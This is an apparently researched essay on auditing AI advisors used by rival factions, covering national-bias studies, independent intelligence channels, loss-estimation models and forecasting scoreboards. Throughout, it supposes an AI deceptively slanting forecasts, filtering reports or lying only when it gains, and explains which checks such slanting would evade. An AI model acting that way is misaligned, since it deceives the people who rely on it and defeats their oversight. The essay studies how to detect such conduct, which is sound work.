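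Abboud and colleagues also measured the effect of rewording the opening sentence while keeping the countries the same. This alone made the answers noticeably inconsistent. Swapping two hostile countries added 1.24 points to that background inconsistency, and swapping two control countries added 0.57. A government that ran a single swap on its own advisor without this kind of comparison could easily mistake background inconsistency for slant.

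The extra unevenness showed up mostly in loaded wording and in who got the blame. With some models, it came from rejecting a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5-122B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did this in 22% of the hostile pairs, a larger Qwen model did it in 14%, and no other company's model exceeded 3%. The two pairs with the highest scores overall were China and Taiwan, and Russia and Ukraine, so the models were least reliable on some of the conflicts where governments would most want advice.

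An AI that serves two factions might also tell each what it wants to hear. Abboud and colleagues tested a mild form of this by stating the user's nationality. The answers often changed, but the net tilt towards the user's country was tiny and was statistically significant in only one of the seven models. Stronger cues can have a much larger effect. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) includes a condition labelled "Chinese patriot", with prompts in French. Under that condition, GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, took China's side in every dispute with Britain, even when the prompt told it to avoid bias. A faction that fills its advisor's instructions with patriotic language may therefore slant the advice it receives.

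### Where the slant comes from

A language model's training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge quantity of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, its developer teaches it to answer questions and behave as an assistant, which makes it a chat model. Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that national bias enters in post-training, although the internet text used in pre-training might seem the more obvious source.

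Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven models from seven companies. In a typical scenario, a military aircraft entered another country's airspace, and the defenders shot it down, killing the crew. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably, and separately which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and its opponent for the second, whereas a model biased towards the label "A" will pick "A" both times. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios and kept the 31 that passed this test consistently. They then swapped the countries' positions and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer.

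The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 log-odds on favouring China, or about a 46% chance of taking China's side. The chat version scored +2.91, or about 95%. Models from six of the seven companies shifted in the direction one would guess from where the developer is based. The two American models and the French one moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The fourth, 01.AI's Yi, moved slightly against it.

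Six out of seven is weak evidence. A fair coin flipped seven times would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight, which is the p = 0.125 that Bladon and Bent report. A second test, which accounts for the size of the shifts, gives p = 0.032. Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The "developer's country" label also overstates the pattern, since for the Western companies it means moving against China, and the French company's model, Mistral, came out against France in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when the prompt was in French (+0.45).

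These are also small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Each can run on one gaming graphics card, and the models that governments are likely to consult are much bigger. The forced choice may also exaggerate the slant. When Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its lean towards China fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and the answers it gave favored China only about half the time. Telling it to be as neutral as possible cut the lean by 56% on the question of who was more justified and by 36% on the reverse question, which isn't enough for a faction to rely on.

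A larger audit, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the target. When a request was only to weaken someone, the odds of refusal were 17% lower if a user on China's side targeted America's side than if the roles were reversed. Swapping two neutral countries made no difference beyond chance. American and Chinese models leaned in the same direction, which casts doubt on the idea that models side with their makers.

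The effect was small, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points, and refusal rates measure a model's willingness to help someone, not its opinion of their chances. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which a real advisor would probably use. Still, their result is a reason not to choose an advisor by its developer's country. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of how four models rate world leaders, also found mixed results. The Chinese model DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

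The training text probably matters too. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They also compared countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and those countries differ in many other ways. But Chupilkin also cites the paper's evidence that Chinese state-coordinated media appears in training data and that further training on such material can shift a model's answers.

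These findings can be reconciled with Bladon and Bent's. All seven of their base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81 log-odds, before any post-training. So pretraining text may make a model's answers vary by language, while post-training shifts its overall position. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have biases their multiple-choice test doesn't detect. They also can't tell whether a company intended the shift or produced it by accident while training for something else, such as politeness.

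*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state media articles, found that state media makes up a substantial share of web data in some languages, as much as 17.8% in Uyghur. It also found that models' answers differ more between languages when the models look things up in state media aimed at foreigners. An advisor that searches the web could therefore pick up a new slant after its training ended.

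Waight and colleagues conclude that governments now have a stronger incentive to control the media to try to influence AI. If A and B are at war, the assessment A gets from its AI advisor may therefore serve B's ends even if the AI has no goals of its own. For example, B could fill the web with stories about its inexhaustible reserves, and A's advisor might repeat them in good faith.

### Who is winning?

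No published audit appears to swap languages or roles and then ask a model for each side's chance of winning, or for the balance of forces. The closest studies are indirect. *The Prompt War* gave models the probability of victory and asked how strongly they would support an intervention. That probability and public support at home were the two main influences on the decision in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.5. The study did not test whether models estimate the probability honestly, but its results suggest that a slanted estimate would affect the advice based on it.

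*AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, tested several models on 400 scenarios and collected over 60,000 answers. All the models were more likely to advise the United States, Britain and France to escalate than to advise Russia or China to do so. This difference may reflect an assessment that the Western countries would win. It may instead reflect how people write about Western interventions, and CSIS attributes it to training data. The recommendations alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

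Casualty figures are more relevant to who is winning, since military staffs use them to judge how much fighting strength an enemy has left. If a model understates the deaths from A's airstrikes whenever A's officers ask in their own language, the officers may conclude that the strikes are failing. But Steinert and Kazenwadel asked about single strikes, many of which killed civilians, and errors about single strikes need not lead to a wrong view of the war.

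A role swap would be harder to use on assessments of who will win than on judgements of conduct, because a country's name is evidence about its chances. The name should make no difference to whether shelling a hospital is a war crime, but a model that gives France better odds than Chad with the same number of tanks may be drawing on sound knowledge of training, maintenance and allies. Using invented countries could avoid this problem but may not remove the slant. Bladon and Bent tried made-up names and found that Qwen most favoured "Zhaodong" and least favoured "Bretherland", while Mistral preferred Bretherland.

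A more serious problem is that swapping the two sides' names can't expose an AI that makes contests look close. Suppose the evidence gives the stronger of two invented armies an 80% chance of winning. An AI that favours A might say 85% when the stronger army is called A and 75% when it is called B, so the swap exposes it. An AI that makes the contest look close says 55% both times and passes, because it treats both sides the same. It would also pass a language swap if it said 55% in every language. Catching it requires evidence about the balance from another source, or a set of questions whose answers have to be consistent with each other.

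None of these audits shows that a model intended to mislead. A model that gives the death toll of a notorious bombing when asked about a minor one has made a mistake, and a model that is more favourable to Ukraine when answering in Ukrainian may only be reproducing what Ukrainians write. The researchers also gave the models nothing to gain from one answer over another, so an AI that slants its advice only when it stands to gain would have had no reason to do so.

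## What can intelligence that does not pass through the AI reveal?

If an AI advisor makes a lopsided contest look close, a faction can find out by examining the contest without the AI's help. This requires an independent channel, which is a source of information that the AI cannot influence during collection, processing or interpretation. Collection means gathering raw material, such as photographs, intercepted messages and reports from spies. Processing means translating, sorting and summarising that material and deciding what to pass on to leaders. Interpretation means judging what it implies about who is winning.

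### Good sensors, misleading summaries

An AI can bias an intelligence channel without tampering with its sensors, by choosing which reports people read. Suppose A's spies and satellites produce 1,000 accurate reports a day, of which 800 suggest that B is weakening and 200 suggest that it is holding firm. A's staff have time to read only 50, so they let an AI choose which ones. If it chooses 25 of each kind, the war will look evenly matched to them.

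They could catch this by drawing, say, 20 reports at random from the original pile. On average, 16 would suggest that B is weakening, and the chance that ten or fewer would is about 1 in 400. A big difference between the random reports and the AI's selection would give A reason to ask how the AI chose. The AI might have a good answer, since one report of a fresh enemy army can matter more than a hundred about broken-down trucks. The check fails if the AI can delete reports from the pile, or if A's staff can read them only in the AI's translation.

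People spoil channels in the same way, often without meaning to. From 2014, British, American and Canadian teams helped to train Ukraine's army and saw firsthand how well it could fight. But British officials wasted what their trainers had learned. They filed the trainers' reports under relations with friendly armies and did not share them at a higher level, according to the historian Hew Strachan in a 2024 essay in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation*.

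Someone can also alter a report before it reaches the reader. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* (Radford, Dai and colleagues, 2023) mentions the American intelligence documents about Ukraine that leaked in 2023. According to press reports, a third party had probably changed the casualty figures to make Russia's losses look smaller.

Speed gives armies a strong reason to let AI do the processing. A human channel that takes days to reach commanders will have little influence on them, however independent it is, if a system like Maven reaches them in minutes. A compromise is to let the AI process everything and have people redo a random sample from the originals, for example by counting the vehicles in one of every hundred photographs. People should also decide where the satellites look, because an AI in charge of that could leave B's empty fuel depots unphotographed.

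Analysts can lose their independence just by reading the AI's estimate before they form their own. Having them write theirs down first takes almost no effort.

### New evidence: counting Soviet missiles

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows the value of an independent channel that brings in new facts. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies feared that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that December they forecast up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The actual number in 1961 was four, according to Garthoff's history of these estimates, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

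US intelligence agencies disagreed about why the Soviets had stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the Soviet engineers had run into problems. Satellite photographs settled the argument in 1961 by showing that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of their bulky first ICBMs and were waiting for a better model. The agencies cut their estimate drastically that September.

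After that, satellites and other sources kept the agencies' current counts accurate, but their forecasts erred in the opposite direction. The table compares some of the forecasts Garthoff reports with the number of ICBM launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
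| June 1961, Air Force dissent | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Photographs can show existing missile silos, but not plans to dig a thousand more. To forecast Soviet forces, the analysts had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted, and they wrongly assumed that those leaders would be satisfied with a force big enough to deter an American attack. A faction can therefore use an independent channel of this kind to judge who is ahead today much more reliably than who will be ahead in five years. If an AI slants only its forecasts, photographs will reveal the slant late, once the forecasts can be compared with what was built.

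Human sources of intelligence can also have a stake in the assessment. During the missile gap, the Air Force, whose budget depended on bombers and missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet ICBMs. The Army and Navy gave the lowest estimates, which were closest to the true number.

An interested party's figure is sometimes more accurate than an independent estimate. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would cut his armed forces by a third, from a strength he gave as 3,624,000. The latest American estimate was 4,325,000. Khrushchev was not a neutral source, but the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, ordered a review. The CIA pressed the military intelligence services to justify their figures in detail, and in many cases they could not. By May the agencies agreed that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct". A faction whose own count differs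 from its AI's should likewise recheck that count before accusing the AI.

### New readers: Team B

In the mid-1970s, a board of outside advisers to President Ford complained that official estimates had been underrating Soviet progress in nuclear weapons. The forecasts from the 1960s support this complaint. The board persuaded George Bush, then director of the CIA, to let outside experts examine the same secret data to see whether it supported different conclusions. Two groups studied technical questions, and a third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. All three became known as Team B, though the name usually refers to Pipes's group.

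The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). It approved of the idea and praised the technical groups, which had a useful exchange with the official analysts. But it found that the selection of Pipes's group had "predetermined" the outcome, since the members all came from one part of the spectrum of opinion. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Garbled, one-sided accounts then leaked to the press.

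Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the choice of members was reasonable because the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been wrong. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had refused to say which side was right, and argued that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is true.

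Wallop's objection is sound, and the later evidence counted against Team B. Garthoff concludes that virtually all its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It predicted a mobile missile defence that the Soviets never fielded. It said that the needs of the civilian economy were not holding back Soviet strategic forces, when Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending. It even treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as a bad sign. The CIA published Garthoff's history, so his verdict on the agency's critics calls for some caution, but the weapons counts do not depend on his opinion.

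The technical groups were useful because new readers can find mistakes in someone's reasoning, but new readers can't supply facts that the data lack. The 1976 files fitted several accounts of what Soviet leaders wanted, and a group chosen for its pessimism picked the pessimistic one. It would probably have done so whatever the files contained, so readers could learn little about the files from its report. Some later official estimates moved towards Team B's view of particular weapons, which Garthoff attributes to additional evidence.

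A faction that asks a panel of retired generals to review its AI's assessment is bringing in new readers. If the generals see only the AI's summary, they have less to work with than Team B, which had access to the underlying data. They will be more useful if they can see the original reports and their prior opinions vary. The Senate committee recommended broadly representative panels for this reason, and wanted the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind estimates to be stated openly.

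The committee also called for more "net assessments", which compare both sides' strengths instead of describing only the enemy's. These would help detect an AI that makes a contest look closer than it is, because the AI must either understate the stronger side or overstate the weaker one. A's leaders can inspect their own army, even if they may struggle to check what the AI says about B's.

### Many analysts, one mistake

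Consulting many human analysts doesn't protect against error if they all make the same mistake. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, prominent experts expected a quick Russian victory. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a post-mortem for the think tank CSIS, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien call this a failure well beyond normal error. They reviewed 181 pieces of research and commentary and found that specialists on the Russian military agreed with each other to a remarkable degree. The review covers only public work, but congressional testimony suggested to them that American and other intelligence agencies had made comparable mistakes.

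Much of the analysis began with counts of equipment and troops. Russia had 900,000 active troops and 1,857 combat aircraft, while Ukraine had 209,000 troops and 160 aircraft. But Russia had only about 175,000 troops on the border, which Strachan considers far too few for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. The counts also left out the Ukrainians' will to fight for their country and what their army had learned in eight years of war in the east.

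Cohen and O'Brien found no deliberate dishonesty. They blame the field's structure. It was small, and most of its members had political science degrees and think-tank careers. These experts cited one another with approval and knew much more about Russia than about Ukraine. Much of their research money came from the US Defense Department, so they had little incentive to play down Russian strength. Some of the people most optimistic about Ukraine were soldiers who had worked with its army.

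If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 181 forecasts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. The actual correlation between the 2022 experts' errors is unknown. But if analysts all start from the same AI's summaries, their errors will probably become more alike, and adding more analysts will then help very little.

Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, rejects much of this indictment, which Cohen and O'Brien had made in the press before they wrote their report. She argues that a quick Russian victory was "far from a consensus view" among people who had studied the Russian military for years. Policymakers and pundits built up an image of Russian might after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and ignored experts who urged caution. One of those experts, the Norwegian analyst Tor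 Bukkvoll, warned in 2016 that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger. Renz also doubts that better analysis would make wars predictable, since morale and leadership are hard to measure and chance plays a large part.

The two accounts may describe different groups. Cohen and O'Brien concentrated on major publications and acknowledged experts, while Renz looked at a wider body of specialists. The people newspapers quote are not a random sample of a field. In both accounts, some people had good reasons to doubt Russia's strength, but their doubts had little effect on decision-makers.

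In 2022 human analysts made a fairly even contest between Russia and Ukraine look lopsided. An AI whose help is in more demand when contests are close would benefit from the opposite error. If a government had asked an AI in January 2022 and been told that Ukraine had a good chance of holding Kyiv, the answer would have been right, even though it contradicted most prominent experts and looked like the slant expected from such an AI. A disagreement between an AI and an independent source is therefore a reason to investigate both, and the number of experts on one side does not show which is slanted.

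Cohen and O'Brien recommend bringing in historians, soldiers and other outsiders to challenge the specialists, and keeping a record of who was wrong. Such a record could also cover an AI.

### Estimating losses and bias together

Biased sources can still be informative if their biases differ. On 21 September 2022, Russia's defence minister said that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died in the war. The same week, Ukraine's defence ministry put the number at 55,510. Radford and colleagues built a statistical model that uses such contradictory claims to estimate the true losses and each source's bias together.

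They collected 4,609 claims about losses in the first year of the invasion, covering 21 kinds of loss, from tanks to civilian deaths. They sorted the sources into seven groups, including Russian, Ukrainian, American and United Nations sources and open-source investigators, who work from public material.

The model begins by assuming that each kind of loss on each side follows a smooth but unknown curve, which gives the expected losses for every day. Adding up the days gives the expected total to date. It then assumes that each source multiplies this total by a factor of its own. A factor of 0.5 means that the source tends to report half the true losses, and a factor of 2 means that it doubles them. On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes an addition:

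log(expected claim) = log(true total) + log(bias factor)

Each source has a separate factor for each side and each kind of loss, so Russian claims about Russian deaths can have a different bias from Russian claims about Ukrainian tanks. The full model also allows for random variation and for claims that give a range, such as "50 to 100".

A single claim can't separate the true figure from the source's bias. A report of 10,000 deaths is consistent with 10,000 deaths and an honest source, or with 20,000 deaths and a source that halves them. The model therefore uses Bayesian inference, starting from the prior belief that sources are unbiased and revising it in light of the data. It also treats a source's biases about the same side as related, so the source's claims about tanks help estimate its bias about helicopters when it has said little about them.

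The computer then looks for the curves and factors that best explain all the claims without requiring implausibly large biases. If the only data were the two claims of September 2022, and the model treated both sources alike, its estimate would be near their geometric mean, about 18,000 deaths. With all the claims included, its estimate was 31,532.

The model estimated that 76,687 Russian and 17,223 Ukrainian military personnel had died by 23 February 2023. The 95% credible intervals, which should contain the truth with 95% probability if the model is right, are wide, running from 38,670 to 139,772 for Russia and from 6,219 to 39,105 for Ukraine. Estimated tank losses were closer, at 3,380 for Russia and 2,051 for Ukraine, and the interval for Ukraine's tank losses is wide enough that either side could have lost more tanks.

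Russian sources reported about 0.3 deaths for every Russian soldier who died, and 4.3 for every Ukrainian soldier who died. Ukrainian sources reported nearly twice the true number of Russian deaths, although the interval, 1.0 to 3.4 times the true number, barely includes no bias. The model showed no systematic bias in Ukrainian claims about Ukraine's own deaths. This is weak evidence of honesty, because the data contain only 67 claims about Ukrainian military deaths from all sources, compared with 523 about Russian ones.

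These ratios measure each source against the model's own estimate, because Radford and colleagues had no set of verified losses to compare it with. If every source had doubled every figure, the claims would fit equally well with unbiased reports of losses twice as high. The model's estimate would then be the doubled losses, because the model starts from the assumption that sources are unbiased. Ukrainian sources also supplied 84% of the claims. A faction that used this method should therefore include something it can verify for itself, such as the wrecks on ground it has captured. It should also keep any one AI from processing all the reports, because the model could not detect a factor that the AI applied to every source.

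A faction could enter its AI advisor's claims into the model as one more source. An AI that made the war look close would tend to overstate the stronger side's losses and understate the weaker side's. The model's separate factors for each side could reveal this, but swapping the two sides' names would not. Nobody appears to have tried the model on an AI, and a careful liar could defeat it. Because the model gives each source a bias that stays constant over time, it would show almost no bias in an advisor that was accurate for a year and lied in the decisive week. An advisor could also report tanks accurately and slant only its claims about morale, which nobody can count.

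### What counting leaves open

Physical evidence is a better guide to what a rival has than to what it will do. American intelligence watched Soviet forces gather near Czechoslovakia in 1968, Afghanistan in 1979 and Poland in 1980 and 1981. The Soviets invaded the first two but not Poland, and Garthoff says the agencies could not tell in advance whether Soviet leaders would commit the troops. In 1962 the agencies unanimously judged that the Soviets would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba, but American spy planes found them there before the deployment was complete.

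Future alliances are just as hard to detect in photographs. As Strachan points out, a major new ally transformed the First World War in 1917 and the Second in 1941, and a perfect count of the armies already fighting would have revealed neither change. Secret technology is also hard to assess, especially in a race between firms, where aerial photographs can show a rival's new data centre but not the quality of the software inside it. An AI trying to make a contest look close can concentrate its slant on such matters. It could concede that A has three times as many tanks as B, then warn that B's allies are about to join in.

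Small factions may have no satellites or spies. They can sometimes get intelligence from an ally, as Ukraine did when the United States warned it of Russia's invasion, but then they depend on the ally's honesty and perhaps on the ally's AI. Simple evidence can still be very informative. In the Second World War, statisticians used the serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate production more accurately than intelligence analysts had. In the textbook version of the problem, the numbers run from 1 upwards and captures are random. If the highest of k numbers is m, a good estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. For example, if the highest number on five captured tanks is 60, the estimate is 71 tanks. The method needs no AI or satellites, but it stops working once the enemy scrambles its serial numbers.

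Leaders may also prefer another account to their own analysts'. Many people in Kyiv struggled to believe the American warnings. In April 1950, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 and judged that this would not necessarily lead it to attack. NSC 68, the paper that set out American strategy for the Cold War, used the number but ignored the judgement. Within two months, the CIA had dropped the judgement under pressure. Leaders who like their AI's account of a war could put the same pressure on their analysts, whose intelligence would then agree with the AI even though it had never passed through the AI.

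## Does a good forecasting record show that an AI is honest?

A faction that cannot check an AI's forecasts against photographs can wait to see whether they come true. After a few hundred questions, the AI's forecasting record is good evidence of how accurate it is on questions of that kind, but much weaker evidence of honesty, because an AI can answer hundreds of questions truthfully and lie about the one where it has the most to gain.

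### How a score rewards honesty

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose A has an 80% chance of holding a city until spring. If the AI says 80%, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If it says 70% or 90%, its expected score is 0.17. In general, when the true chance is p and the AI states q, the expected score is

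p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from luck, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true belief. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. Suppose A scored the AI on the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. If the AI believed the probability was 80%, saying so would give an expected gap of 0.32 and saying 100% would give 0.20, so it would do better by exaggerating.

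Calibration is another common test, but a weak one on its own. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose A's staff ask about a hundred battles and toss a coin each time to decide which army's chances to ask about. An AI that always says 50% will be almost perfectly calibrated, even though it has made every battle look close. Its Brier score of 0.25 would at least show that its forecasts were useless.

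Because the score squares errors, a small slant barely worsens it. Shading a forecast by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to an AI's expected score on that question, and shading it by 5 points adds 0.0025.

This matters because a proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing but its score. Suppose that every 10 points of false closeness earn the AI an extra $1 million in fees for its help, and that A fines it K dollars times the squared slant. A slant of d then earns $10 million × d and costs K × d², so the most profitable slant is $10 million / 2K. With K at $100 million, the AI does best to slant by 5 points. A would have to raise K to $500 million to get that down to 1 point, and no fine of this form would make complete honesty the AI's best choice, because the first sliver of slant costs almost nothing. (A real fine would also have to depend on outcomes,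 since A cannot observe the slant itself.)

### How accurate current systems are

The most prominent public record comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from statistics such as share prices and counts of riots. The other half are "market questions" from platforms where people bet on events or forecast them. One of these was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June and September 2025.

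The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, put the superforecasters' Brier score at 0.081 and that of the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty. A few months later, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, put the gap at 0.017, or about one year of AI progress.

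With a gap of 0.017, an AI as good as the superforecasters could have slanted every answer by 13 points and still matched the best models of the time. Or it could have answered nineteen questions out of twenty honestly and been off by 58 points on the twentieth, for example by giving a 95% favourite a 37% chance. On the leaderboard, either slant would have looked like slightly lower ability.

That gap has since roughly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.16 and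 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it.

The institute acknowledged that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024. It compares them with today's AI systems by statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable over time. It also said the results are more consistent with parity between the two than with an AI lead.

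Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024, when the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. It also argued that few of the questions resemble the hard geopolitical problems its clients bring. The institute's own examples of market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute, but the institute had already conceded the point about the old human forecasts, and anyone can check the questions.

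### Copying the market

Good Judgment's other complaint is more relevant to honesty. ForecastBench shows entrants on its main leaderboard the current market price for each market question, which is in effect a crowd's estimate of the probability. Bastani and colleagues had reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

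*The Copier Line* (Dominus, posted August 2026) examined how much forecasters improve on the price they are shown. Of the 527 entries tested, 442 did significantly worse than they would have done by submitting that price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few entries out of 527 will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, both beating the price on an uncorrected test (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers those figures worth reporting because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

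ForecastBench also runs its own basic models, which have no search tools, both with and without showing them the price. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, Dominus found that these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Specialised systems that can search for news may do much better without a price. A forecast close to the price also isn't proof of copying, since two good forecasters will often agree.

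If an AI copies market prices, its record mostly reflects the judgement of the people who set them. A's leaders would learn little from that record about how the AI will answer when there is no price to copy, as with a secret plan to cross a river in March. Prices may also come to depend more on AI. The co-founder of one forecasting start-up expects AI systems to dominate the consumer prediction markets soon, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

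Dominus also found that about half the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%. An AI could build much of a good record on nearly settled questions like these, but a faction most needs to know how the AI behaves on contested ones.

### Head-to-head results

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions in the same season. It scores a team of the ten best bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026). The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals individually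 beat every bot.

In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants may not be the world's best and that the cup's forecasts extend only four months ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December. For now, the best AI systems seem to be about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within months. Governments have taken an interest, and according to The Straits Times, a start-up called Mantic has already done work for the British government.

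Accuracy of this kind can make people trust AI forecasters more than the records justify. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) argues that one advantage of AI forecasters over prediction markets is that they aren't after the user's money, so the user doesn't need to treat them as adversaries and can expect a sincere attempt even at a question that nobody will ever be able to grade. That may well be true of today's products, but when an AI sells help to warring factions, the factions need to find out whether its attempts are sincere.

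### How many questions would reveal a slant?

To check whether their AI makes favourites look weaker than they are, A's staff can compare the average probability it gave favourites with the share of favourites that won. If the AI gave favourites a 60% chance on average and 70% of them won, it may have a 10-point slant, or the favourites may have been lucky.

The number of questions needed to tell these apart depends on how often A is willing to be wrong. A common standard is 5% significance, which means that A would wrongly accuse an unslanted AI 5% of the time, and 80% power, which means that A would catch a slanted one 80% of the time. The number of resolved questions required is then roughly

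n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the average slant and p is the chance of the event. (The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values from the normal distribution for that significance and power.) For outcomes near even odds, p(1 − p) is about 0.25, which gives the figures below.

| Slant | Added to average Brier score | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points on every question | 0.01 | about 200 |
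| 5 points on every question | 0.0025 | about 800 |
| 10 points on one question in twenty | 0.0005 | about 78,000 |

The last figure is so large because the honest answers dilute the average slant to half a point. At ForecastBench's pace of 500 questions every two weeks, collecting 78,000 would take six years, even if every question resolved immediately. If A knew which twentieth of the questions to suspect, it could test only those. It would then need 200 suspect questions, which it could get from a total of about 4,000.

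Larger lies are much easier to catch. If an AI kept giving favourites a 50% chance of winning when their true chance was 90%, a dozen contests would be enough to expose it.

An AI that slants its forecasts to make contests look close will understate side A's chances when A is ahead and overstate them when A is behind. If A's staff average the errors in A's chances over both kinds of contest, the errors cancel and the AI looks unbiased. The staff need to average the errors in the favourite's chances instead, whichever side is the favourite, because the AI understates those in both kinds of contest.

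Leaderboards are even worse at detecting slants, because a Brier score mixes the slant with everything else that makes a forecaster inaccurate. Even if A could compare its AI with an honest twin that had the same information and answered the same questions, A would need about 800 questions to detect a constant 10-point slant from their Brier scores, four times as many as with the direct comparison. Real comparisons have no honest twin and often too few questions. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' result on market questions rests on only 57 resolved questions. With 57 questions near even odds, A could reliably detect a constant slant by direct comparison only if it were about 19 points or more.

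### An innocent slant towards fifty-fifty

A slant in the record may have nothing to do with strategy. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, found that language models hedge towards 50%. A model may forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. Even when the outcome is certain, it will often forecast 95% and explain that unexpected things might happen. The researchers suspect that this comes from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers.

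A's leaders should therefore not take a tilt towards fifty-fifty as proof of deliberate slanting. They can also correct it without knowing its cause. Alur and colleagues use Platt scaling, which uses a system's past forecasts to estimate how far to push new ones away from 50%. In its simplest form, it multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by whatever constant best fits the system's record. For example, turning 60% into 85% takes a multiplier of about 4.3, which would also turn 70% into 97%.

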